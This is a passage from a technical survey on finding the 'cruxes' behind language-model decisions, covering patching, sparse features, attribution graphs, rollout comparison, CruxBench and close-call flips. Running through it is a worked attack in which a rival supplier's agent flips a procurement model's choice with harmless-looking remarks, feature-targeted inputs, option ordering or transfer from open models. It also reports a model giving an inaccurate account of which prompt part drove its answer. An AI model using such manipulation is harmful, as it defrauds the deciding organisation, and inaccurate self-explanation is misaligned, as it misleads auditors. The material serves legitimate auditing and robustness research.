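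Exact patches can also improve the estimates for unpatched activations. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many of the errors on a single prompt have the same sign, so the typical error in a small patched sample can be used to correct the other estimates. This lowered the error by up to 26% compared with using the same computing time to patch the activations with the largest estimates. For effects averaged over many prompts in a factual-completion task, corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error by 75% to 79%. Someone investigating a single disputed decision should expect the smaller gain.

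### From activations to features with names

Patching may identify an activation that carries the effect of the founding year, but not what the activation represents. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features drawn from a large dictionary. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write it as

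$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$$

Here **x** is the activation, v_i is the fixed direction that represents feature i, f_i is how strongly that feature is active, b is a constant and ε is what the features don't capture. The autoencoder is trained to reproduce the activation accurately while using few features at once. A person then names a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly and checking which words it makes more likely.

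In both kinds of patching, the analyst can change the strengths f_i instead of h. To remove a feature, the analyst sets its strength to zero and runs the later layers. To amplify it, the analyst multiplies its strength by a number above one. If removing "inexperienced company" from the 2023 run makes the model give the contract to A again, the feature is a crux. As with input edits, the result can depend on the replacement value, which may be zero, the feature's average or its opposite.

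### Removing a gender signal from a classifier

Marks and colleagues used sparse features to find and remove an unintended crux. They trained a classifier on the internal activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could get every training example right by learning gender instead of profession. They then tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

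The researchers used gradient estimates to find 67 features that affected the classifier's decisions. They inspected each one and judged 55 irrelevant to profession, such as features that promote words associated with women in biographies of women. They set those 55 to zero.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Output matches gender | Accuracy on worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
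| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Removed, then retrained on the same data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The match with gender dropped by 33 percentage points, so removing the features must have flipped at least 33% of the decisions. Accuracy on profession also rose, so general damage to the model can't explain the drop. Removing 55 individual neurons worked much less well, even though the researchers chose them using the gender labels. After that removal, accuracy on profession was 75.5%, and the output still matched gender 73.2% of the time.

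The experiment shows that the 55 features together were a crux for many decisions, but not which of them mattered in any particular biography. A smaller set might have been enough. Marks and colleagues also judged the features' relevance themselves, knowing that they had deliberately made gender a misleading cue. Someone auditing a supplier's model would not know in advance what to look for, and might accept a feature that looks relevant but isn't.

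### Tracing a decision through an attribution graph

A list of features doesn't show how one leads to another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, draw the connections in an attribution graph, which covers one output token on one prompt. They train a set of features to imitate the model's MLPs, and then hold the attention patterns fixed so that the features affect one another linearly. The arrow from feature s to feature t has the weight

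$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

where a_s is how active s is and w is the strength of the connection between them. The input to any feature is the sum of its incoming arrows, so an analyst can start from the output and trace it back to words in the prompt. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Pruning typically cuts the number of features and other nodes tenfold and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained, after which people group similar features by hand.

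The graph is a hypothesis, since the imitation may reach the same output in a different way from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues test it by changing features in the original model. In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The graph showed one path that worked out the last digit and others that estimated the size of the sum. When the researchers reversed the features for the final 6 of 36, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The answer stayed about the same size but its last digit changed, as expected from the graph, so these features were a crux for the answer. It is less clear why the answer was 98. Adding 9 and 9 would give a last digit of 8, but reversing the features for the 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 plus 6 would suggest.

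Another graph traced how a smaller model completed the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". One path ran from Jordan's name to basketball, and another from "plays" and "sport" to sports in general. Suppressing the features on either path sharply reduced the model's preference for "basketball" but had a smaller effect on the features on the other path, which supports the idea that the two paths are separate.

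Grouping and labelling features by hand limits how many decisions anyone can study. In 2025 Ameisen and colleagues found that no automatic grouping method covered all their cases. *ADAG* (2026) automates the whole process, from tracing the graph to describing groups of features in words. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave the feature descriptions to a language model and asked it to group them. On 100 questions about capitals that required an intermediate step, the model found a group for that step in 97. They also annotated 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia text automatically and had a language model pick out the interesting ones for people to review. That is encouraging for screening many decisions, though the capitals task had a known step to find, and an unexpected crux in a supplier file would not be known in advance.

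### Building an input around a feature

An outside adversary rarely has the control over a model needed to remove a feature, but may be able to activate the feature by adding something to the input. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) did something close to this with an image classifier in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*. Ordinary adversarial examples change pixels in patterns that look like noise to a person. Casper and colleagues instead adjusted the internal settings of an image generator so that the changes would look like objects or textures a person could describe.

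Researchers searched for a patch that would make the classifier choose a particular wrong class across many images and positions. Patches designed to turn bees into flies contained coloured circles, which suggested that the classifier associates a bee plus colourful balls with a fly. To test this, they pasted an ordinary picture of a traffic light into a picture of a bee. The classifier had been 55% confident that the original showed a bee, but was 97% confident that the new picture showed a fly. A person would still see a bee, so the correct answer had not changed.

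The copy-and-paste test rules out the possibility that the generated patch worked through some hidden pattern. But it is a proof of concept. For most attacks, the researchers tried up to ten natural pictures, and the examples they show are the six most affected out of 50.

Their search was for a wrong class and not for a particular internal feature, and people named the feature only after seeing the patches. An adversary who already knows an internal crux could run the search in the other direction and look for an input x′ that

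$$\text{maximizes } f_i(x') \quad\text{while leaving the acceptable answers unchanged}$$

In the supplier case, B's agent might have a language model write harmless remarks about A and keep those that most strongly activate the "inexperienced company" feature. A true remark that A has just moved out of its first office might work as well as the founding year, and a filter that deletes founding dates would miss it. The agent would still need to run the model on the full file to confirm that the decision flips, because a feature can be active without changing the decision.

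### What these methods miss

These methods leave some of the computation unexplained. The autoencoders used by Marks and colleagues missed 1% to 15% of the variation in activations. Their method can measure how much this remainder affects a decision, but not what it represents. Ameisen and colleagues' largest imitation of an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts, which excluded prompts where the model was very confident. Attribution graphs correct for the difference on a given prompt by adding error terms, but the graphs don't show what produced those errors. The original graphs also showed what information attention moved between tokens, but not why. If the model attended to the founding date when it should have attended to the audit, the graph could miss the reason. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation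 Through Feature Interactions*, later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

Disabling a component can fail to reveal a crux because other components sometimes compensate for the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which these backups restored about 70% of the lost effect. Suppose a component adds 1.0 to supplier A's score of 0.4. Without a backup, removing it would lower the score to −0.6 and flip the decision. If a backup restores 0.7, the score falls only to 0.1 and A still wins. The component then doesn't appear to be a crux, but it and its backup form a joint crux because disabling both would flip the decision.

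Feature names can also be wrong, or right only for one prompt. The features that Ameisen and colleagues grouped under Michael Jordan include one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. The label may be good enough to explain the basketball answer, but it would mislead anyone trying to predict which other sentences activate the feature. A company that deletes a feature labeled "inexperienced company" from its model might also remove something useful. Testing a feature on new inputs, as Casper and colleagues did with the traffic light, is a better check than judging whether its name is plausible.

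All of this requires the model's weights, the learned numbers that define it, or at least access to its activations and gradients. A company that rents a model, or an outsider, can't run these tests if they can only send queries and see the answers. Both can run them on models with published weights, and Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for making attribution graphs. An adversary might still reach a closed model by looking for cruxes in an open one and trying the resulting sentences on the closed one. Casper and colleagues built patches using several classifiers they had full access to, and the patches also worked on another classifier they had left out of the search.

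An attribution graph also explains only one token at a time. If a model writes two pages of reasoning before it names supplier B, the final "B" may just repeat a conclusion from the first page. A graph of that last token could lead back to the words "so B is the safer choice" without showing what made the model write them.

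## Finding cruxes in a language model's reasoning

When a language model writes out its reasoning, an analyst can read it to look for cruxes. In the supplier case, the model might reason in one rollout that A's audit no longer counts because it is two years old, and choose B. In another rollout on the same file, it might accept the audit and choose A. Whether the audit still counts is then a crux in Reber and colleagues' sense, because the rollouts differ on it and the answer may have changed the conclusion.

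They compare three ways of finding such cruxes. The simplest is to ask the model, before it works on the case, which questions its decision will depend on. An analyst can also generate one rollout and extract the premises it relies on, or generate many rollouts and compare them in pairs. Asking in advance shows what to find out before deciding. But only a comparison can show that a question divides the rollouts, because a single rollout that accepts the audit doesn't show that another would reject it.

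Reber and colleagues tested all three on forecasts, where each rollout ends with a probability for a yes-or-no event. They used 59 games from March Madness, the American college basketball tournament, and 15 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus on subjects such as elections and bankruptcies. Each team had three scouting reports, and GPT-5.4-nano generated nine rollouts per game, one for each pairing of the two teams' reports. For each Metaculus question, GPT-5-nano generated 29 or 30 rollouts, each with its own web searches.

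### Comparing rollouts in pairs

An extractor model reads two rollouts and lists the factual questions on which they disagree. It writes each crux as a neutral yes-or-no question and records each rollout's answer. The question must concern something checkable that comes before the conclusion, so "is B the better supplier?" would not qualify. The extractor also compares rollouts that reach the same conclusion, because their reasoning can still conflict. One may predict few turnovers (lost possessions) and pick a team for that reason, while another predicts many turnovers and picks the same team for its rebounding.

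Nine rollouts make 36 pairs, and each pair produced about 4.5 cruxes, many of them the same question in different words. Finding the duplicates is the expensive part. With n rollouts and κ cruxes per pair, the number of cruxes K and the number of comparisons between them are

$$K = \kappa\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}, \qquad \frac{K(K-1)}{2} \approx \frac{\kappa^2 n^4}{8}$$

Doubling the number of rollouts multiplies the number of comparisons by about 16. On average, there were 12,978 comparisons per basketball game and about a million per Metaculus question.

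To save time, Reber and colleagues compared cruxes with a reranker, a model that scores how well two texts match in a single pass without writing anything. They instructed it to treat two cruxes as the same if resolving one would necessarily resolve the other, then scored each pair in both orders and averaged the results. For the main test, they also drew only 25 cruxes from each list, which left 1,225 comparisons per game or event. The scoring took 6.4 hours of GPU time, compared with an estimated 550 on the same hardware for a language model that writes a judgement on each pair.

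A clustering step then turns the scores into a list of distinct cruxes. It starts with every crux in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups that are most similar on average. The final number of groups is the one that stays the same over the widest range of similarity thresholds. In basketball, two rollouts gave a median of 4 distinct cruxes and nine gave 28. The count showed no sign of levelling off, so a tenth rollout would probably have added more.

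### How well a model predicts its cruxes

To compare predicted cruxes with those discovered in the rollouts, Reber and colleagues clustered the two lists together and counted the share of clusters that held cruxes from both. This share is hard to interpret by itself, because a crux that matches nothing forms a cluster of one, which can never be shared. They therefore computed a permutation baseline, which keeps the clusters as they are and shuffles the labels "predicted" and "discovered". With 25 cruxes on each list, a cluster of c cruxes ends up with both labels with probability

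$$p(c) = 1 - 2\binom{25}{c}\Big/\binom{50}{c}$$

This is 0 for a cluster of one, 0.51 for a cluster of two and 0.95 for a cluster of five. The baseline is the average over all clusters.

| Cruxes compared with the discovered ones | Basketball: overlap | Baseline | Metaculus: overlap | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 13.4% | 39.2% | 39.9% | 70.9% |
| Predicted, reduced list | 14.6% | 41.4% | 35.1% | 56.9% |
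| From one rollout, reduced list | 18.8% | 25.1% | 48.5% | 44.0% |

The reduced list leaves out discovered cruxes that came from pairs containing the chosen rollout, because they would match that rollout's cruxes too easily. The baselines for one rollout are lower because a single rollout yields fewer cruxes, about 12 per game and 6 per Metaculus question.

The overlap between the predicted and discovered cruxes was below the baseline in 55 of the 59 games and 13 of the 15 events. Reber and colleagues describe this as doing worse than a random shuffle, which gives the overlap expected if both lists were random samples from the same pool. This is a more demanding standard than guessing, because twenty-five questions about unrelated subjects would barely overlap with the discovered cruxes. The result means that the predicted cruxes are not a representative sample of the discovered ones. The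 discovered cruxes were not too varied to match, since two random halves of them overlapped 3.4 times as much as the predicted and discovered lists did.

The Metaculus result is less clear. The clustering left only about five clusters per event, so an overlap of 39.9% means about two were shared, compared with three or four under the shuffle. In two events, one cluster contained 49 of the 50 cruxes. Three quarters of the discovered cruxes shared a cluster with a predicted one, compared with 23% in basketball, but clusters this broad may match topics rather than questions. Also, the model that predicted the Metaculus cruxes was given only the question, while the rollouts had search results and cited, for example, the restructuring of Spirit Airlines when forecasting whether its rival Frontier would go bankrupt.

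One rollout did much better than a prediction, but its cruxes still missed many of the discovered ones. In basketball, they shared a cluster with 28.6% of the discovered cruxes, against a baseline of 37.8%. Reber and colleagues conclude that high-stakes decisions need many rollouts. Comparing those rollouts in pairs may not be necessary, however. When the researchers extracted cruxes from each rollout separately and pooled them, the overlap in basketball was 28.2%, against a baseline of 30.8%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having several rollouts. Comparing them in pairs also records which rollouts took which side.

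### Could the wording or the models explain the gap?

Predicted cruxes tend to be vaguer than discovered ones. For the game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one predicted crux was whether free throws would become a decisive factor, while a discovered crux was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. In basketball, 91% of the discovered cruxes stated a value like this, compared with 32% of the predicted ones. When the researchers asked for more specific predictions, 97% stated a value, but the overlap stayed at about 17%. Its gap below the baseline narrowed from 24.7 to 16.4 percentage points only because the baseline fell. Rewriting the discovered cruxes to be vaguer didn't close the gap either.

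The result went in the same direction for three open-weight models. The overlap was 38.3% for Qwen3 32B (baseline 52.3%), 14.4% for Gemma 4 31B (baseline 30.3%), and 11.5% for gpt-oss-120b (baseline 18.6%). The sets of cruxes were smaller for the last two models. Models were only about one percentage point better at predicting the cruxes of their own rollouts than the cruxes of another model's rollouts.

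The size of the gap depends much more on the extractor. From the same rollouts, GPT-5.4-nano extracted 160 cruxes per game and Qwen3 32B extracted 59, and switching to Qwen3 shrank the gap by about 11 points. The prompt may matter too. In the basketball prompt they quote, Reber and colleagues ask for facts on which "reasonable analysts" would disagree, which isn't quite the same as asking for facts on which the model's own rollouts will disagree. They did ask about independent copies of the model in one of the Metaculus prompts, and the gap appeared there too, but it's hard to say why without the search results.

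The matching is the weakest part of the measurement, because nobody compared it with human judgements. The researchers chose the reranker's instructions by checking them against labels from GPT-5.4-nano on 2,000 pairs of cruxes. That model labelled only 34 pairs as matches, and the clustering put about two thirds of them together. Only 3 of the 34 paired a predicted crux with a discovered one, which is the kind of match the overlap counts. If the reranker often misses such matches, the true overlap is higher than reported, but three examples are too few to estimate how often it does.

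### What a disagreement does and doesn't show

The overlap counts every crux equally, whether it would swing the forecast or hardly affect it. In 30 of the 59 games, all nine rollouts picked the same winner. Rollouts in those games took both sides of each discovered crux and still made the same pick, so many of these cruxes probably couldn't flip the decision on their own. A pick is unlikely to depend on whether a team forced 23 turnovers in one earlier game. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that some disagreements may arise only because one scouting report mentions a fact that another leaves out. The gap also appeared in the 29 games where the picks differed, with an overlap of 16.0% against a baseline of 40.5%. Even there, a disagreement may accompany a different pick without causing it. For example, if the rollouts that reject A's audit also doubt its cost estimate, that doubt could be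 responsible for every choice of B.

Because the method looks for differences between rollouts, it also can't find a belief that they all share. If the supplier rollouts differ on June delivery and the audit but all contain the assumption that A is cheaper, comparing pairs would list only delivery and the audit. B wins only if both of those go against A, whereas reversing the cost assumption would be enough by itself, so the list would omit the finding with the most power to flip the decision.

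Extraction from a single rollout can find a belief that the rollouts share, because a model is prompted to name the premises the forecast depends on, whether or not they appear in other rollouts. In basketball, only 37% of the cruxes extracted from one rollout shared a cluster with a discovered crux, against a baseline of 58%. Some of the others may be shared premises that comparing rollouts in pairs could not find, so the discovered cruxes are an incomplete reference for judging extraction.

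All three procedures also depend on what the model writes. If the sentence about A's founding year lowers A's score but the reasoning never mentions the date, reading the reasoning won't reveal that effect. The remedy in every case is to treat the list as candidates, change each one in the input and rerun the model.

### Weighing a crux by its value of information

The value of information, defined earlier as the average drop in uncertainty that an answer brings, gives each crux a weight. Suppose the belief that A is the better supplier is 0.5, and that learning the answer to some question will move it to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal chance. The entropy is 1 bit at 0.5 and 0.72 bits at both 0.8 and 0.2, so

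$$\mathrm{VOI} = 1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.72 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.72\right) = 0.28 \text{ bits}$$

A question's value also depends on the chance of each answer. If a yes would move the belief from 0.5 to 0.9 but has only a 5% chance, a no would leave it at about 0.48, and the question is worth only 0.03 bits. This low value is sensible for a reviewer choosing what to research, but it would mislead one worried about tampering, because an adversary who forges a document can make the unlikely answer appear in the file. The relevant measure for tampering is how far the belief moves once the answer changes.

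Reber and colleagues leave this kind of weighting to future work. An analyst could roughly estimate a crux's weight from existing rollouts by comparing the average forecast when the model answered yes with the average when it answered no. But the estimate would also include the effect of any other beliefs that tend to go with each answer.

Dai and colleagues built CruxBench around this measure, using prices on the prediction market Polymarket as the beliefs. They selected 293 questions and a period of up to 30 days for each. Eight models received the same news articles from before the period, and each wrote one crux that should be resolved during it. Another model then determined when and how each crux was resolved, and the researchers compared the average market price in the 24 hours before it was resolved with the average in the 24 hours after.

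A market shows only the answer that came true, so nobody can compute the value of information of a single crux this way. Instead, the benchmark scores each move from an old price p to a new price p′ by its Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$p'\log_2\frac{p'}{p} + (1-p')\log_2\frac{1-p'}{1-p}$$

Averaged over the possible answers, this score equals the value of information as long as the old price is the average of the possible new prices, weighted by their probabilities. The average score over many questions therefore estimates how informative a model's cruxes typically are. In the example above, a move from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2 scores 0.28. A crux that can't be resolved scores zero.

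Because market prices move anyway, a randomly chosen moment scored 0.007 bits on average. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at 0.016, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.014 and GPT-5.4 at 0.013. The other five models scored between 0.009 and 0.012, which the researchers could not distinguish from random timing. The evidence for the top three isn't overwhelming, since the significance tests weren't corrected for testing eight models. Choosing the moment with the largest move in hindsight would have scored 0.129. For scale, suppose the audit result in the original supplier case were unknown and equally likely to go either way. Learning it would shift the supplier model's probability by about 0.016 bits, even though the result decides which supplier wins.

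The score depends heavily on timing. One prediction market was on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6's crux was whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1's was whether a suspect would be both arrested and charged. The price jumped when police arrested two suspects, so Claude's crux scored 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, when traders had already reacted, and DeepSeek's crux scored 0.002 bits. Also, 64% of the cruxes resolved as "no" because the event hadn't happened by the deadline, and such resolutions often move prices very little.

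Higher-scoring cruxes tended to be more useful. When Dai and colleagues gave three other models the cruxes from Claude Opus 4.6 along with their answers, the average squared error of the models' forecasts fell from 0.198 to 0.176. Across the eight models, the benchmark score correlated strongly with general capability (r = 0.90), so newer models may do better, but the benchmark can't easily test them because their training data may include the events. CruxBench also measures how well a model identifies what moves a market, and a model could be good at that and still fail to predict where its own rollouts will disagree.

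### Asking whether an edit would flip the answer

An analyst who already has an edit in mind may want to know only whether it would flip the decision. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, tested whether models can predict this. They ran each model several times on an original prompt and on an edited one, and counted a flip if the most common answer changed. Separately, they showed the model both prompts and asked whether its answer would change.

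One example added a short misleading statement to a problem from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths questions. The correct answer was 623, but with the addition, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all ten. Both models had answered the original problem correctly, and both said the addition would not change their answer.

In another task, a model has to identify which part of a prompt affects its answer most. Claude Opus 4.7 received a puzzle whose answer is 60 minutes, or one hour. The prompt included a request for the answer in hours and an instruction to give a smaller number than the calculation suggested. The model ignored that instruction and answered 1 in all five runs. Removing the instruction did not change the answer, while removing the request for hours changed it every time, usually to 60. When asked which part mattered most, however, the model chose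 the instruction it had ignored. A reviewer who relied on that explanation would have protected the wrong part of the prompt.

A high success rate on such questions can be misleading. If a model's answer flips in only 5% of cases, always saying "no" is right 95% of the time. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a simple rule, such as always giving the most common answer, and call the difference skill. A skill of 0 means doing no better than the rule, and 1 is the upper limit. Of 18 models tested on nine tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average skill, at 0.147. Some smaller models showed more skill at predicting flips than several stronger ones.

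The researchers had a language model propose edits to prompts from about 100 datasets, ran the target model to see which edits flipped its answer, and sent failed proposals back for revision. They then rewarded the target model for correct predictions about itself. This training improved average skill on the benchmark for all three model families tested, and training on one type of question often helped with others, though unevenly. Training on longer conversations with simulated users and tools improved two of the models on the benchmark but made Qwen3-8B worse.

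After training, Qwen could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could, so the improvement doesn't show that the models gained special access to their own decision processes. Another pair of models did show an advantage for self-prediction. These mixed results agree with the one-point advantage that Reber and colleagues found. Since another capable model may predict the target model's flips about as well as the target can, an adversary doesn't need the target's cooperation to get ideas for edits. Zeng and colleagues warn that a model's explanation of why it refused a request can help an attacker as well as an auditor, but in their early tests such explanations had only small effects.

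### Resampling the steps in one rollout

The methods so far look for facts that matter. Another approach is to look for the sentence in a rollout that led the model to its decision. One way to find it is to interrupt the model after each sentence, demand an answer, and see when the answer changes, but this can pick out a sentence that comes too late. Suppose the model writes "I should check whether the audit is recent enough" and, a little later, "The audit is two years old, so it doesn't count". The answer would probably change after the later sentence. But if the model nearly always reaches that conclusion once it has decided to check, the earlier sentence made the difference.

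Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, address this by letting the model continue. At each sentence, they generate 100 rollouts that keep it and 100 that start again just before it, so that the model writes something else. They discard replacements that mean much the same as the original, and compare the final answers:

$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{answer} \mid S \text{ replaced})\;\big\|\;p(\text{answer} \mid S \text{ kept})\,\big]$$

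If the model chooses B in 70% of rollouts that keep the sentence about checking the audit and in 30% of rollouts that replace it, that sentence scores 0.49 bits. The sentence about the audit's age would score much lower if the model still reached the same conclusion when that sentence was replaced.

In their data, calculations scored highest when measured by interrupting the model, while sentences that make a plan or express doubt, including those where the model goes back on an earlier step, scored highest when measured by resampling. If the resampling result carries over to decisions, the crux may be the model's choice of what to examine. An outsider could then influence the outcome by drawing the model's attention to the audit, without changing any fact about it.

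The main results come from 20 rollouts by one model with 14 billion parameters, on ten maths problems chosen because the model solved them between 25% and 75% of the time. The researchers also applied their methods to other reasoning models. Results from two other methods, based on the model's attention, correlated only weakly with those from resampling (rank correlations of about 0.2). The rollouts averaged 144 sentences, and testing every sentence in a rollout of that length would take at least 14,400 new rollouts. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* reports that small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations can predict which sentences are important. This would take much less computation for anyone with access to those activations.

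Resampling replaces a sentence in the model's reasoning and measures the effect, unlike a comparison of existing rollouts. It still doesn't isolate a single fact, because the replacement can differ from the original in several ways. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) also caution that written reasoning doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer, though they argue that it can still reveal a lot.

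### Choosing a procedure

Extraction is cheap. At the prices Reber and colleagues paid, asking in advance cost about 1.2 cents per game, extracting cruxes from one rollout cost 0.13 cents, and comparing all 36 pairs cost 6 to 8 cents. These figures exclude the rollouts, which cost far more when each one involves long research. Checking the results can also be expensive. In a case as close as the supplier decision, detecting an effect the size of the audit's took about 90 runs of each version, so testing ten candidates would take about 990 runs. A sensible rule is to spend on checking in proportion to the stakes, and to economize on extraction only when there are very many decisions.

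| Stakes and budget | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Deciding what to find out before any rollout exists | Ask the model in advance, and treat its answers as suggestions |
| Many low-stakes decisions | Extract premises from the one rollout that already exists, and test a few by editing the input |
| A decision worth several rollouts | Extract premises from each of five to nine rollouts and pool them, keeping those that all the rollouts share |
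| A high-stakes decision | Also compare the rollouts in pairs, then test every serious candidate, alone and in likely combinations |
| A dispute about why one rollout went the way it did | Resample its sentences, starting with plans and changes of direction |

Five of the nine basketball rollouts gave 61% of the distinct cruxes found across all nine, and seven gave 83%. The reviewer should keep adding rollouts as long as each one adds new cruxes that survive testing.

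This rule is for someone protecting a decision, who needs a fairly complete list of cruxes. An adversary needs only one crux that flips the decision, so it may be enough to ask a model for suggestions and try them one by one.

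## How a decision can flip while its correctness does not

The claim that a decision flipped while its correctness stayed the same could mean three things. The right answer may have stayed the same while the model moved away from it. The model may have moved from one acceptable answer to another, so its decision was correct both before and after. Or a few targeted decisions may have become wrong while the model's accuracy over many cases hardly changed. Supplier B's agent could profit from any of these, but they look very different to someone grading the decisions.

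### Acceptable-answer sets

Telling these situations apart requires the set of acceptable answers for each input x, written 𝒜(x). A decision f(x) is correct if it belongs to this set. Suppose an adversary makes an answer-preserving change, which turns x into x′ but leaves the set as it was. The result is an error if

$$f(x) \in \mathcal{A}(x) \quad\text{and}\quad f(x') \notin \mathcal{A}(x)$$

and a close-call flip if

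$$f(x) \neq f(x') \quad\text{and both } f(x),\, f(x') \in \mathcal{A}(x)$$

A close-call flip is possible only when at least two answers are acceptable. It is also the most literal case of a decision flipping while its correctness does not. Accuracy is the share of test cases in which f(x) belongs to 𝒜(x), so a few errors among a thousand cases can be hard to notice.

An ordinary adversarial example makes the model give a wrong answer. Xu and colleagues, for instance, required that every added remark leave the full set of correct answers unchanged, and they counted a success only when the model chose a particular wrong option. When a question had several correct answers, they asked instead whether one particular option was correct, yes or no. So none of their flips could be close-call flips. They note that decisions without an agreed reference answer would need different criteria.

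The set has to come from somewhere. If the options have a measurable value V, the grader can accept everything within some tolerance τ of the best:

$$\mathcal{A}(x) = \{\,o : V(o) \ge \max_{o'} V(o') - \tau\,\}$$

If supplier A is worth 100 to the company and supplier B is worth 98, both are correct choices under a tolerance of 3, but only A is correct under a tolerance of 1. A flip from A to B is therefore a close-call flip under the wider tolerance and an error under the narrower one.

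Often the only available standard is human judgement, and the way people give it affects which options count as acceptable. Suppose 60 of 100 raters choose supplier A and 40 choose supplier B. All 100 may consider both suppliers acceptable and have picked one because the form required it, or 60 may accept only A and 40 only B. The votes are the same, but only in the first case does everyone recognize a close call. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, propose asking each rater for a response set, which lists every option the rater considers reasonable. They compared five commercial language models as judges of whether text was toxic. The judge selected by the usual validation methods performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable ratings. They trace such failures to differences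 in how people and models choose when several answers seem reasonable but the form allows only one.

### A thousand supplier choices

Suppose the company makes 1,000 supplier choices. In 100 of them, both suppliers are acceptable, with A worth 100 and B worth 98. At first the model splits these close calls evenly between A and B. An adversary then makes it choose B in all 100, without changing the other 900 choices, which are worth about 100 each.

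| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Close calls won by A | 50 | 0 |
| Close calls won by B | 50 | 100 |
| Value of the close calls | 9,900 | 9,800 |
| Value of all 1,000 choices | 99,900 | 99,800 |
| Additional choices graded wrong | | 0 |

The company loses 100 out of about 100,000, or 0.1%, and its measured accuracy doesn't change. B's close-call wins double from 50 to 100. The adversary needed only 50 flips, because B had already won the other 50 close calls.

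A flip from the best option to another acceptable one costs the company at most the tolerance τ, so n such flips cost at most nτ. The loss from an error has no such limit, since the new supplier might never deliver. But the company's loss is a poor guide to how much an adversary would spend. If each contract earns its supplier a profit of 5, B gains 250 from an attack that costs the company 100.

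B's agent might be able to flip decisions by changing only the order in which each file lists the suppliers. *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2023) attributes order effects to uncertainty among the top options combined with a bias towards certain positions. *Utility Engineering* (2025) interprets them as a model expressing indifference in a forced choice by always picking the option in the same position, and finds that they become rarer in larger models. Whichever explanation is right, if the supplier model picks the first-listed supplier in every close call, a random order would produce the even split in the table, and listing B first in every file would give B all 100.

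### Why close calls are cheap to flip

When the margin is smaller, more changes can flip the decision. Suppose harmless remarks about A shift its score by random amounts that are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2. If A leads by 0.1, about 31% of remarks would flip the decision, so B's agent would need about three tries on average. With the original margin of 0.4, about 2.3% would flip it, and the agent would need about 44 tries on average. With a margin of 1.0, the chance is about one in 3.5 million per remark. An agent who can add several remarks at once needs less luck, since three remarks that each lower A's score by 0.15 would together overcome a margin of 0.4.

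Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026) observed this pattern in *Consider, Then Choose* when they shuffled lists of 20 options. They measured how certain Qwen3-8B was by scoring each option separately, so the order couldn't affect the result. Shuffling changed more than a third of the answers when the top option had a probability below 0.8, but only 7% when it had at least 0.999. In at least 90% of the flips, the old answer, the new one or both were among the three highest-scoring options. But when the model chose from the whole list, its average confidence stayed between 93% and 99.5% at every level of certainty. Anyone looking for vulnerable decisions should therefore also score the options one at a time.

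Each of those questions had exactly one correct answer, so the experiment is evidence about small margins and not directly about close calls. The two often occur together, because a model whose scores follow the value of the options will give nearly equal scores to options of nearly equal value. But either can occur without the other, because the margin depends on the model's scores, while the grading standard determines whether a decision is a close call. In the clinical dilemmas that Chandak and colleagues used, for example, the models may have had wide margins even though both recommendations were medically reasonable.

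Cruxes matter most in close calls. A reviewer who knows the right answer can catch an error without knowing what caused it. But in a close call more than one answer is acceptable, so checking the answer doesn't show whether the model had a good reason for it. To judge whether the model chose B for a good reason, the reviewer has to know whether the audit or the founding year tipped the decision. Disagreement between rollouts, which Reber and colleagues use to find cruxes, can also help the reviewer find the close calls.

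Small margins can make a result fragile even without an adversary. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by people's votes between pairs of answers. Removing 0.003% of the votes, about one in 33,000, changed which model ranked first. The researchers used an approximation to find the most influential votes, then removed them and recalculated the ranking exactly, so every change they report is real. The search can miss other small sets of votes that would change the ranking. If a company is choosing a model and either of the top two would suit it, those few votes are a joint crux of a close call.

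### Errors that an accuracy figure hides

An adversary may instead accept a few errors, as long as nobody notices them. Suppose the supplier model makes the right choice in 950 of 1,000 test cases, and an attack makes three more choices wrong. Accuracy falls from 95% to 94.7%. Its standard error, the typical amount by which it would vary from one random sample of cases to another, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{1000}} \approx 0.007$$

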